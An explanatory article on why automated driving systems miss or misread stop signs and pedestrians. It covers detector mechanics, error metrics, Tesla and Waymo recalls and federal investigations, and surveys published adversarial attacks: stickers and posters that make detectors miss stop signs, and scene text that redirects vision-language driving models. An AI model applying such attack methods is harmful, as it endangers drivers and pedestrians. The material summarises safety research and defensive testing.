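# Missed stop signs and missed pedestrians: how automated detection fails, and what that means for self-driving cars

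## How a car detects stop signs and people, and how it can fail

Object detection in a road vehicle means using sensor data to find things that matter to driving, such as stop signs, pedestrians and other cars. A trained program called a detector marks each object with a box, a class ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software then estimates where those objects are heading and determines whether the car should brake. Driverless taxis depend entirely on this process. Many ordinary cars use a shorter version for automatic emergency braking or to show the speed limit on the dashboard.

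Stop signs and people pose different problems. A stop sign stands still, has a standard shape and colour, and legally requires cars to stop. People vary in size and posture, and someone about to step into the road may be half hidden behind a parked car.

### Who is driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. It sets federal standards, collects crash reports and investigates defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also a US agency, investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot require them.

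How much a missed object matters depends first on whether a human is supposed to be watching. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. According to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 driver assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the driver remains fully responsible for driving. A Level 4 system, which NHTSA calls an automated driving system, is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, classifies its cars as Level 4. NHTSA avoids the word "self-driving" because, it says, the word describes what a vehicle is doing at some moment and not necessarily what it can do, and people too often misapply it to cars that need an attentive driver.

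*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes sign recognition up to Level 2 as a supplementary pair of eyes for the driver. One of its examples is a feature Tesla was then testing, which slowed a Model Y for every traffic light it detected, including green ones, unless the driver confirmed that the car should go on. If such a system misses a stop sign, the driver may still brake, but in an empty self-driving taxi there is nobody to notice the mistake.

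### Cameras, lidar and radar

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides sensors into passive and active ones. A camera is passive. It collects the light that reaches it, so its pictures get worse in the dark. Lidar and radar are active, which means they emit energy and measure what comes back.

Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return. The distance to a surface is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. A pulse returns from a wall 30 metres away in about 200 billionths of a second. Millions of these measurements each second form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots that traces the surfaces around the car. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, and according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) it measures range, angle and velocity.

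Each sensor has weaknesses. Cameras recognise signs well but measure distance and speed poorly, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Radar works at night and through fog and measures speed accurately, but it produces a coarse picture, is less sensitive to stationary objects, and receives only weak reflections from pedestrians.

Only a camera can read the face of a sign, because the red field and the word STOP are differences of colour on a flat plate. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates the colour resolution of both lidar and radar as "none". Lidar can still detect the plate. A sign's retroreflective coating sends light back towards its source, so the sign appears in lidar data as a small, flat, unusually bright patch at a known distance. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar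 and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built at the chip company Qualcomm that uses this patch to guide the camera. They report that beyond 100 metres, even several combined lidar sweeps put only a handful of points on a sign, which may be enough to suggest a sign but is far too few to trace letters. A stored map can supply the position of a permanent stop sign, but not that of a school bus's folding stop arm.

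The camera, for its part, needs enough pixels. How many it gets follows from simple geometry, because light travels in straight lines through the lens:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a post 1 metre tall is 40 pixels tall in the image at 50 metres, 20 at 100 metres, and 10 at 200 metres. The last figure is close to what real systems face, since Lazar and colleagues say a traffic sign can shrink to 10 by 10 pixels at 200 metres.

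A longer focal length makes distant objects larger in the image but narrows the view. A detector may fail on an object only a few pixels in size, which is why the setup described in *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has several front cameras with different fields of view. The formula also shows why a single image is a poor guide to distance. A 1-metre post at 50 metres and a 2-metre post at 100 metres are both 40 pixels tall, so their height in the image cannot distinguish them. Lidar can, because it measures distance directly.

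### From pixels to boxes

A car's camera takes about 30 to 60 frames a second. The detector receives each frame as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue.

The detector is a neural network whose layers turn this grid into features. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a corner, a wheel or a pair of legs. The grid usually becomes coarser along the way, until each cell holds a list of numbers that summarises a patch of the image. This makes small objects harder to detect. Lazar and colleagues note that the visual trace of a sign 200 metres away often disappears as the grid becomes coarser.

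The network uses these features to propose boxes that may contain objects. Gammelli and colleagues describe two classic methods. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, lays template boxes over every cell of the feature grid, commonly nine per cell in three sizes and three shapes. It scores each template for whether it holds an object of any kind, shifts and stretches the promising ones to fit, and then assigns classes. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Its original version divided the image into 7 by 7 cells and predicted two boxes but only one set of class probabilities per cell, so it could not separate several small objects inside one cell. Later versions have closed much of the accuracy gap with two-stage detectors.

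The detector chooses each object's class from a list that its designers fixed before training. If "person in a wheelchair" is not on the list, the detector can only label such a person as another class or miss them.

The network now has many more boxes than there are objects, so the program removes the extra ones in two steps. One step discards every box that scores below a set confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose best box scores 0.45 is left out of the result.

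The other step removes duplicates, since several boxes tend to land on the same object. How far two boxes coincide is usually measured by their overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their overlap is 0.6.

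The procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. If the limit is 0.5, it deletes one of the two boxes above. That is correct if both boxes mark the same person, but if they mark two people, one standing partly behind the other, the program deletes a pedestrian the network had found. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that fixed limits don't adjust for crowding, occlusion (the hiding of an object behind something else) or the detector's uncertainty, and so often discard valid detections or keep false ones. DETR, a detector from 2020 that Gammelli and colleagues also cover, doesn't need suppression because it learns during training to output each object once and to label its unused slots "no object".

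### Misses and false alarms

To count a detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with boxes people drew by hand. A reported box is a hit if it has the right class and its overlap with a hand-drawn box meets a set threshold, often 0.5. An object with no matching box is a miss, or false negative. A reported box with no matching object is a false alarm, or false positive.

Say that a set of test images shows 100 pedestrians (the numbers are invented). The detector reports 95 boxes. Of these, 90 match a pedestrian and 5 mark a litter bin or a poster. There are thus 90 hits, 5 false alarms and 10 misses, and three ratios follow:

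- Precision is the share of reports that are right: 90 ÷ 95, or about 95%.
- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found: 90 ÷ 100, or 90%.
- Miss rate is the share that it failed to report: 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. It is always one minus recall.

Now the testers lower the confidence threshold. The detector finds 5 more pedestrians but produces 20 more false alarms. The miss rate falls to 5% and precision falls to 95 ÷ 120, or about 79%, even though the network has not changed. A miss rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms, because anyone can lower it by accepting more of them. A car cannot accept them all, since braking hard for a litter bin is dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

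### From boxes to brakes

Tracking links an object's boxes across successive frames to give it a path and a speed, which a single frame can't show. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) describes a common design in which the tracker stores the position, area and shape of each object's box, and how fast the position and area are changing. The tracker uses these to predict where the box should be in the next frame. It then pairs predictions with new detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. An object keeps the same identity number as long as its predictions keep being paired with new detections.

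A tracker can keep some detections that the threshold would discard. The tracker in *Single-Eye View* (2026) matches high-scoring boxes to tracks first, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks, so a weak detection can continue a track that a strong one began. Misses that persist across frames are dangerous, but a miss in one frame is often harmless because at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames.

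Many trackers model a box as moving and growing at a steady rate, which suits pedestrians better than signs. The post from the earlier example grows from 20 to 22 pixels between 100 and 90 metres, but from 100 to 200 pixels between 20 and 10 metres. Lazar and colleagues replaced the steady-rate assumption with two models that allow for this acceleration.

Once a car has tracked a sign, it still has to interpret it. The same team added a classifier that estimates how much of the sign is hidden, whether it is readable and whether it applies to the road the car is on. For example, a car may correctly detect a stop sign that faces a side street, but it doesn't need to stop for that sign.

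The next step is prediction, which estimates where each moving object will be over the following seconds. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that radar is useful here because it supplies speed and heading. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns that choice into pressure on the brakes. Gammelli and colleagues stress that such components each run at their own rate rather than taking turns, and that each uses the latest output of the others, which may already be slightly old.

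Some newer systems replace much of this chain with a single network that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. The steps are harder to tell apart in these systems, but Gammelli and colleagues think a robot must still perceive, decide and act in some form.

### Three kinds of failure

When a car runs a stop sign or hits someone, the fault can lie at quite different points of the chain.

Sometimes the system **never detects** an object that is there. Lazar and colleagues report that their full system missed 0.49% of signs in Qualcomm's own data, or about one in 200.

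**A system can detect an object but misunderstand what it means.** The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

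A car can interpret a scene correctly and still respond wrongly. For example, it might correctly identify a stop sign and determine that the sign applies to it, but brake too late to stop at the line.

A car's behaviour often doesn't reveal which kind of failure occurred. NHTSA opened the evaluation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* based on a media report from Atlanta in September 2025. A car that steers around a bus has presumably detected it, but investigators would need the car's internal records to tell whether its software failed to recognise the stop signal or recognised it and planned a way past anyway.

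## Why stop signs are missed or misread on ordinary roads

A car must detect a stop sign while it still has room to stop, and at that distance the sign looks small. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*² ÷ 2*a* before it stops. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, with firm but ordinary braking of 3 m/s², that is 15.6² ÷ 6, or about 41 metres. A standard US stop sign is 0.75 metres wide, so at 41 metres its width in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1,000 × 0.75 ÷ 41, or about 18 pixels. The letters of STOP are a third as tall as the sign, or about 6 pixels.

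In practice, the software also needs time to confirm the sign and begin braking. If this takes a second, the car travels another 16 metres, so the detector must find the sign at about 56 metres, where it is 13 pixels wide.

Suppose instead that a tree hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away. Stopping in time requires braking at about 6 m/s², which most passengers would call an emergency stop. From 10 metres, it requires 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. A test that scores images one at a time would count a sign detected at 10 metres as a success, even though the car could not stop in time.

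### What hides or disguises a stop sign

Leaves break up a stop sign's octagonal outline and cover part of its red face. A branch that left a sign clear in March may cover half of it by July. This is worse than random error because the sign looks nearly the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the others. If a detector missed the sign in 10% of frames and each miss were independent, it would miss ten consecutive frames only about once in ten billion approaches.

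Signs also wear out. Magnussen, Le and colleagues, in *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, cite a 2016 study of 97,314 signs in Utah that found damage on almost 7% of them. Vandalism caused at least 22% of that damage, affecting at least about 1.5% of all the signs, and age, weather and collisions may account for much of the rest. Faded and cracked signs were the most likely to reflect too little light, which matters at night, when much of the light a camera receives from a sign is reflected from the car's own headlights.

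Too much reflected light is also a problem. *SafeStudent Driving* (2026) describes a small test of a system for teenage drivers, in which the program often found speed-limit signs at night but failed to read the numbers. The paper attributes this to headlight glare, reflective sign material, motion blur and the low resolution of distant signs. Accuracy may well drop less at night for stop signs, because they have no number to read and an octagon is probably easier to recognize than digits when the image is blurred.

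Snow can cover a stop sign's face, and fog can obscure its edges. Magnussen and colleagues add that raindrops can blur parts of the image and frost can block the lens. A car should at least recognise when its view has deteriorated. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system for city streets and motorways, can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it escalated the case to an engineering analysis, which examines whether the system recognises glare and dust and warns the driver. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA lists nine crashes in the case, one of them fatal, but the case concerns visibility in general, not stop signs specifically.

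Other signs are in plain view but still hard to interpret. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a 2020 summary of a talk about Tesla's software, mentions stop signs waved by construction workers, hanging off school buses, or appearing with other signs. A worker's paddle commonly reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. Drivers have to obey it only while the worker is showing it, so a car should not stop for a paddle lying in the back of a truck.

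Some US stop signs have a small plate underneath that exempts right turns. A car that recognises the octagon but can't read the plate will stop before turning right when it doesn't have to, and may surprise the driver behind. A sign meant for one lane may also be visible from the next, where a turning lane splits off beside a through lane. A car that assigns the sign to the wrong lane could run it.

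A detector can also mistake a picture of a sign for a real one. Magnussen and colleagues give the example of a speed-limit sticker on the back of a van. A billboard that shows a stop sign poses the same problem, because the colours, shape and letters are all correct. A car that can measure distance could tell the picture from a real sign. A printed octagon 2 metres wide at 100 metres fills as many pixels as a real sign at about 38 metres, but lidar would show a large flat panel at 100 metres and no small plate at 38.

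### Tesla's search for hidden signs

At the ScaledML conference in February 2020, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's work on stop signs behind foliage. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, his engineers noticed the problem partly because the boxes around these signs flickered. One would expect a box to flicker when the detection's score hovers near the confidence threshold, appearing in one frame and disappearing in the next.

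The engineers trained a model to look for partly hidden stop signs, using images they already had. They sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images, then used the tens of thousands they received to improve the detector. The electric-car news site Electrek reported that Karpathy compared finding the right data to finding a needle in a haystack.

This method works best when the network detects a sign in some frames and misses it in others. If the network never detects a half-hidden sign, there is no flicker to reveal the failure. The search model may also miss the sign, because it learned from examples the engineers already had.

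*How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (2020), a set of notes on Karpathy's work, describes a stop-sign test set divided into conditions such as heavy rain or snow, heavy occlusion and tilted signs. Tesla tracked each condition separately and kept adding cases its fleet encountered. An overall average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if heavily occluded signs make up 2% of a test set and the detector misses half of them, those misses add only one percentage point to the total miss rate.

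Tesla's design has changed a good deal since early 2020, when its software combined the outputs of 48 networks and its cars had radar and ultrasonic sensors to help the cameras. At *Tesla AI day 2021*, Karpathy presented a network that turns the images from eight cameras into what he called a "vector space", a three-dimensional model of the surroundings that includes the positions of kerbs, cars, traffic lights and traffic signs. In 2024 Tesla went further with version 12 of FSD, which uses a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking in city driving. Its cars now use only cameras to perceive the road.

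A three-dimensional model has to place each sign at some distance, which a camera can't measure directly. *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) reported complaints from owners whose cars stopped well short of certain junctions. One owner measured the signs and found that those on exit ramps were about 48 inches tall, against 30 inches in his neighbourhood. If a network had learned to treat every stop sign as 30 inches tall, it would place a 48-inch sign at 30/48, or 62.5%, of its true distance. A car that meant to stop 5 metres before the sign would then stop 8 metres before it. This fits the complaints, but Tesla has not confirmed the explanation, and some people who discussed it thought sign size was irrelevant.

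### How often detectors miss signs

No carmaker or robotaxi company appears to publish the share of stop signs that its deployed system misses. The public evidence is mostly research on traffic signs in general.

The Qualcomm team's miss rate of 0.49% is among the better ones. If it held for stop signs in ordinary driving, a car that passed 20 a day would miss one about every ten days. However, that figure comes from the company's own data, and a system's results can change a lot from one dataset to another. Magnussen and colleagues cite a sign-recognition system that scored 98.2% on German images but 95% on Italian ones, which means its error rate nearly tripled. They add that test images which closely resemble the training images inflate a score, and that at the time of their survey the United States had no standard set of test images for traffic signs. Developers could each report more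 than 95% accuracy, and no one could tell whose system was better.

Results from moving cars tend to look less impressive. *SafeStudent Driving* reports that its program averaged 83.25% accuracy over 12 clips of real driving, with a median of 84.5%. The researchers sampled frames at intervals and counted a result as correct only if the program found the sign, classified it and read it properly. A car gets many frames of each sign, so these figures are weak evidence of how many signs the program would miss altogether. Twelve clips are also too few for a reliable rate.

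Production cars are harder still to test from outside. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) examined sign recognition in several commercial car models, only two of which supported stop signs. The dashboards generally do not show detections as they happen. After one model detected a stop sign, it displayed the symbol until the car had passed the sign. This is sensible design, because the sign is still there when a lorry blocks the view. But a tester watching the dashboard can tell only that the car detected the sign at some point, not how many frames it missed.

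In a public survey by Carlton and Eshete, 56.6% of respondents said that access to test data would make them more comfortable with sign recognition in automated cars. Carlton and Eshete recommend that manufacturers disclose how they evaluated their systems, both at launch and regularly afterwards.

### What a stored map adds

A car with a detailed map does not depend on its camera alone. The map lists the positions of permanent signs, so once the car locates itself on the map, it can predict a stop sign at a junction before the camera has enough pixels to show one. Carlton and Eshete point to an international standard for exchanging such map databases, which they say could assist sign recognition.

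An example with invented numbers shows the benefit of a map. Suppose the camera picks up a reddish patch behind some leaves, and such a patch is three times as likely to appear when a stop sign is there as when it is not. At an arbitrary point on the roadside, the odds of a stop sign might be 1 to 100. The patch raises them to 3 to 100, or about 3%, and the software rightly ignores it. Where the map lists a stop sign, the odds might start at 99 to 1, and the same patch raises them to 297 to 1, or more than 99%.

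An outdated map can mislead the car in the same way. Suppose the software puts the odds of a stop sign at 1 to 1,000 at any junction where the map doesn't list one. Even if the car's view is 200 times as likely with a sign as without one, the odds rise only to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, and the car may drive through a stop sign that the county put up last week. If the county has removed a sign that the map still lists, the car may stop unnecessarily, and moving a sign can cause both errors.

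Temporary signs are the hardest case. A map made in advance won't show the portable stop sign that a road crew sets out when a traffic light fails, or the stop paddle a worker holds, so the car has to rely on its sensors to detect them. A car designed to be cautious would stop whenever the map or the camera indicated a stop sign, but it would also make more unnecessary stops.

### When the car detects the sign and drives on

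Cars also run stop signs they have detected. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could roll through all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had deliberately introduced this function, called "rolling stop", in October 2020, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It worked only if it was enabled in the car's settings, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car came to a full stop.

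Tesla's software had to recognise an all-way stop to roll through it, so the fault lay in what the car did after recognising the stop. Detection still mattered because the car was meant to roll through only if it detected no pedestrians. If it had failed to detect a child, it could have rolled through anyway. Tesla wrote that it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function, and disabled it with a software update after two meetings with NHTSA.

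A larger recall, covering 362,758 cars, followed in February 2023. Regulators had pressed Tesla to make it, according to Fortune (2023). In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2023) said the cars might enter a stop-sign junction without a complete stop or go straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* refers more mildly to the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain junctions with a stop sign, particularly empty ones. This wording implies that the car had detected the sign and that people objected to how briefly it stopped, whereas NHTSA's description does not give a cause.

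On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic-law violations by cars using FSD. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

These incidents seem to involve more than one kind of failure. In some complaints, the car allegedly failed to detect a traffic light's state correctly and display it, which points to a perception failure. In other cases, the car apparently came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove off, which is harder to explain as a failure to detect the light. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. A fault that recurs in one place suggests a local cause, such as the layout of the lights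 or an error in stored map data, but NHTSA does not give one.

NHTSA's investigation may cover stop signs, although they are not among the violations the agency names. In a follow-up letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA defines the alleged defect to include improper responses to "signs" in general, and asks Tesla to describe a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control". By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

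For each crash, the letter requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system perceived the relevant signals, signs and lane markings, whether that perception was correct, whether it conflicted with map data, and what the car planned to do. These records could show whether the system missed a sign or signal, misread it, or made a bad decision.

The investigation has moved slowly. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of Tesla's answers to 23 February 2026, after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. In March, Electrek counted the case as one of three open federal investigations into FSD. It was apparently still unresolved in October, when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among the regulatory concerns facing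 Tesla.

Without such records, outsiders can establish little even about a fatal crash. On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic, killing its 82-year-old driver. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but blacked out the crash description and software version. Electrek thinks the system was probably FSD, since Tesla's basic Autopilot does not respond to stop signs, but it could not rule Autopilot out. The report gives a speed before the crash of 4 mph, which is consistent with a rolling stop but hard to reconcile with a fatal impact. The car may have missed the sign, detected it and rolled on, or been running a system that does not respond to stop signs. The driver may also have pressed the accelerator.

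## Stop signs altered on purpose

Since 2017, researchers have tested whether altering a stop sign can make a car miss or misread it. Such signs are called adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose so that a neural network gets them wrong, although a person would not. Early experiments used a network that labelled cropped pictures of signs. Later ones used detectors, simulated cars and production cars, and patterns that worked well in one setting often failed in the next.

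### Stickers and cropped pictures

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered full-size stop signs so that a neural network would classify them as "Speed Limit 45". They tried a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, stickers that imitated graffiti, and black and white stickers that resembled abstract art. They had full access to the network.

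For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The network read "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs of the poster, all 15 of the abstract stickers and 10 of the graffiti stickers. The researchers then filmed signs with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. The network misread the poster in 100% of those frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, read a stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

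Both networks were classifiers, which give an image a single label, and the researchers had cropped each image to the sign beforehand. A detector has to find the sign in an image of the whole street. When the researchers cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit less often, falling from 100% to 70% of cases on one network and from 80% to 60% on the other. The networks still misclassified the sign in at least 90% of cases.

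In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the same photographs and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected every altered sign in the photographs, and detected altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts and wrote that the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

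They attributed this to the cropping. With the camera from the previous section, a stop sign is 18 pixels wide at 41 metres and 150 pixels wide at 5 metres. Cropping and resizing turns both into a picture 32 pixels wide, which removes most of the change in size that a moving car's camera records. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely, so a pattern has to work wherever it falls inside the box. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes.

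Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one.

### Attacks on detectors

But within months, in December 2017, members of the same group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which included altered stop signs that a detector missed. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with large changes to stop signs. A person would probably notice the changes, but would still recognise a stop sign.

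In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their method to make a detector miss the sign altogether. They designed a poster and a set of stickers using only YOLO v2, then ran the same videos of the altered signs through both YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the altered sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
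|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The videos show that altered stop signs can fool a detector, but they are weak evidence of whether a car would stop. They began 30 feet, or about 9 metres, from the sign. With ordinary braking of 3 m/s², a car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 17 mph or less. A car travelling at 35 mph would need to start braking more than 30 metres before the point where the videos began. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would defeat a complete driving system.

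They also made stickers that caused YOLO v2 to report stop signs that were not there. When they put several on a cupboard and an office wall, this happened in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### Does the car run the sign?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how altered stop signs affect a whole driving system. They printed signs from three earlier attacks, placed them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. From the videos, they calculated how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates. The car had a tracker, a planner and a controller, and approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

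The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran it. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time.

The average success rate was misleading because it gave every distance equal weight. Against YOLO v2, the attack's average was 71.2%, the highest of all. But more than three quarters of that figure came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

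Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where a detection still affects whether the car can stop. The simulated car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average. That average excludes combinations of detector and speed at which the car also ran some unaltered signs. For the redesigned attack on YOLO v5, the rate was 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

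The finding that the older attacks never worked also depends on how hard the car brakes. The paper's stopping distances, about 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph, correspond to braking at about 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. When the researchers reduced braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, one of the older attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car that brakes gently needs to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

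A simpler simulated car did worse in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The car travelled at 85 km/h and braked as soon as it detected a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped for the unaltered sign but drove past the altered one. However, 85 km/h is far above the usual speed on roads with stop signs, and the car lacked the planning software that Wang and colleagues included.

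Patterns can also make a simulated car stop when it should not. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a pattern on the road surface made a complete driving program stop, while a patch of random noise did not. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patterned T-shirts meant to make a detector report pedestrians as a stop sign. The car would then misidentify the people but might still stop for them.

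### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first paper to claim a successful attack on a production car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs. The broadest test so far is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by much of the same team as the 2023 simulations. The researchers tested four of these five cars, all from model years 2023 or 2024: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which car they left out or which result belongs to which car.

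Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one car recognised both. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using two public detectors and three published methods. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. They drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a car park, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have.

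Only 2 of the 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.67%. The papers that introduced the methods reported an average success rate of 51.6% for patterns tested on detectors they were not designed for. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs each time. For stop signs alone, the rate is 2 out of 12.

The researchers think the cars' memory for signs is one reason the rate was so low. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds. An attack on a car with this kind of memory has to hide the sign throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after a single brief detection.

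Suppose an approaching car has *m* chances to detect and store a stop sign, and an attack succeeds on each with probability *x*. The attack hides a real sign throughout the approach with probability *x*^*m*, and makes the car store a fake sign at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *x* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a fake one 97% of the time. When the researchers applied this reasoning to the sticker attack on YOLO v2, its success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%.

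The formula treats the periods as independent, but the sticker stays the same throughout the approach. A detector that misses the sign in one period may well miss it in the next, so the real success rate could be higher.

Memory alone can't explain the results, either. The one car without a memory for stop signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that missed altered stop signs had one. The researchers could not say why that car was vulnerable.

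The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. They drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 35 mph it takes about 3 seconds, which gives the detector far fewer chances to find the sign.

A later test fits the prediction that fake signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests of fake speed-limit and children-crossing signs made with an image generator. The researchers drove two production cars past the signs ten times per scenario, and the fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. They did not test stop signs this way, partly because one of the cars did not recognise stop signs.

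### Cars that read words in the scene

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together and answers in words. Such a model might follow an instruction printed on a billboard, which a conventional detector cannot do because it can only report classes on its list.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gave such a model six camera views of a street and asked it to plan the car's next action. The researchers had edited the images. In one example, the model treated the text of an advertisement as a direction and planned a right turn. In another, it followed an instruction to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign, but stopped when the researchers added checks. These individual examples show that the errors can happen, but not how often.

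Text in a scene can cause trouble without changing the model's decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for longer, which could delay braking in a car.

### What this means for ordinary driving

Only simulated cars ran altered stop signs in these studies. The tests on production cars measured what the dashboard displayed while a person drove. They show that stickers can make at least one popular car miss a stop sign, which matters if its driver relies on the display or if similar software controls the brakes.

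However, someone who wants to cause a crash has easier options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign, or knocking it over, takes much less expertise than designing a pattern. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

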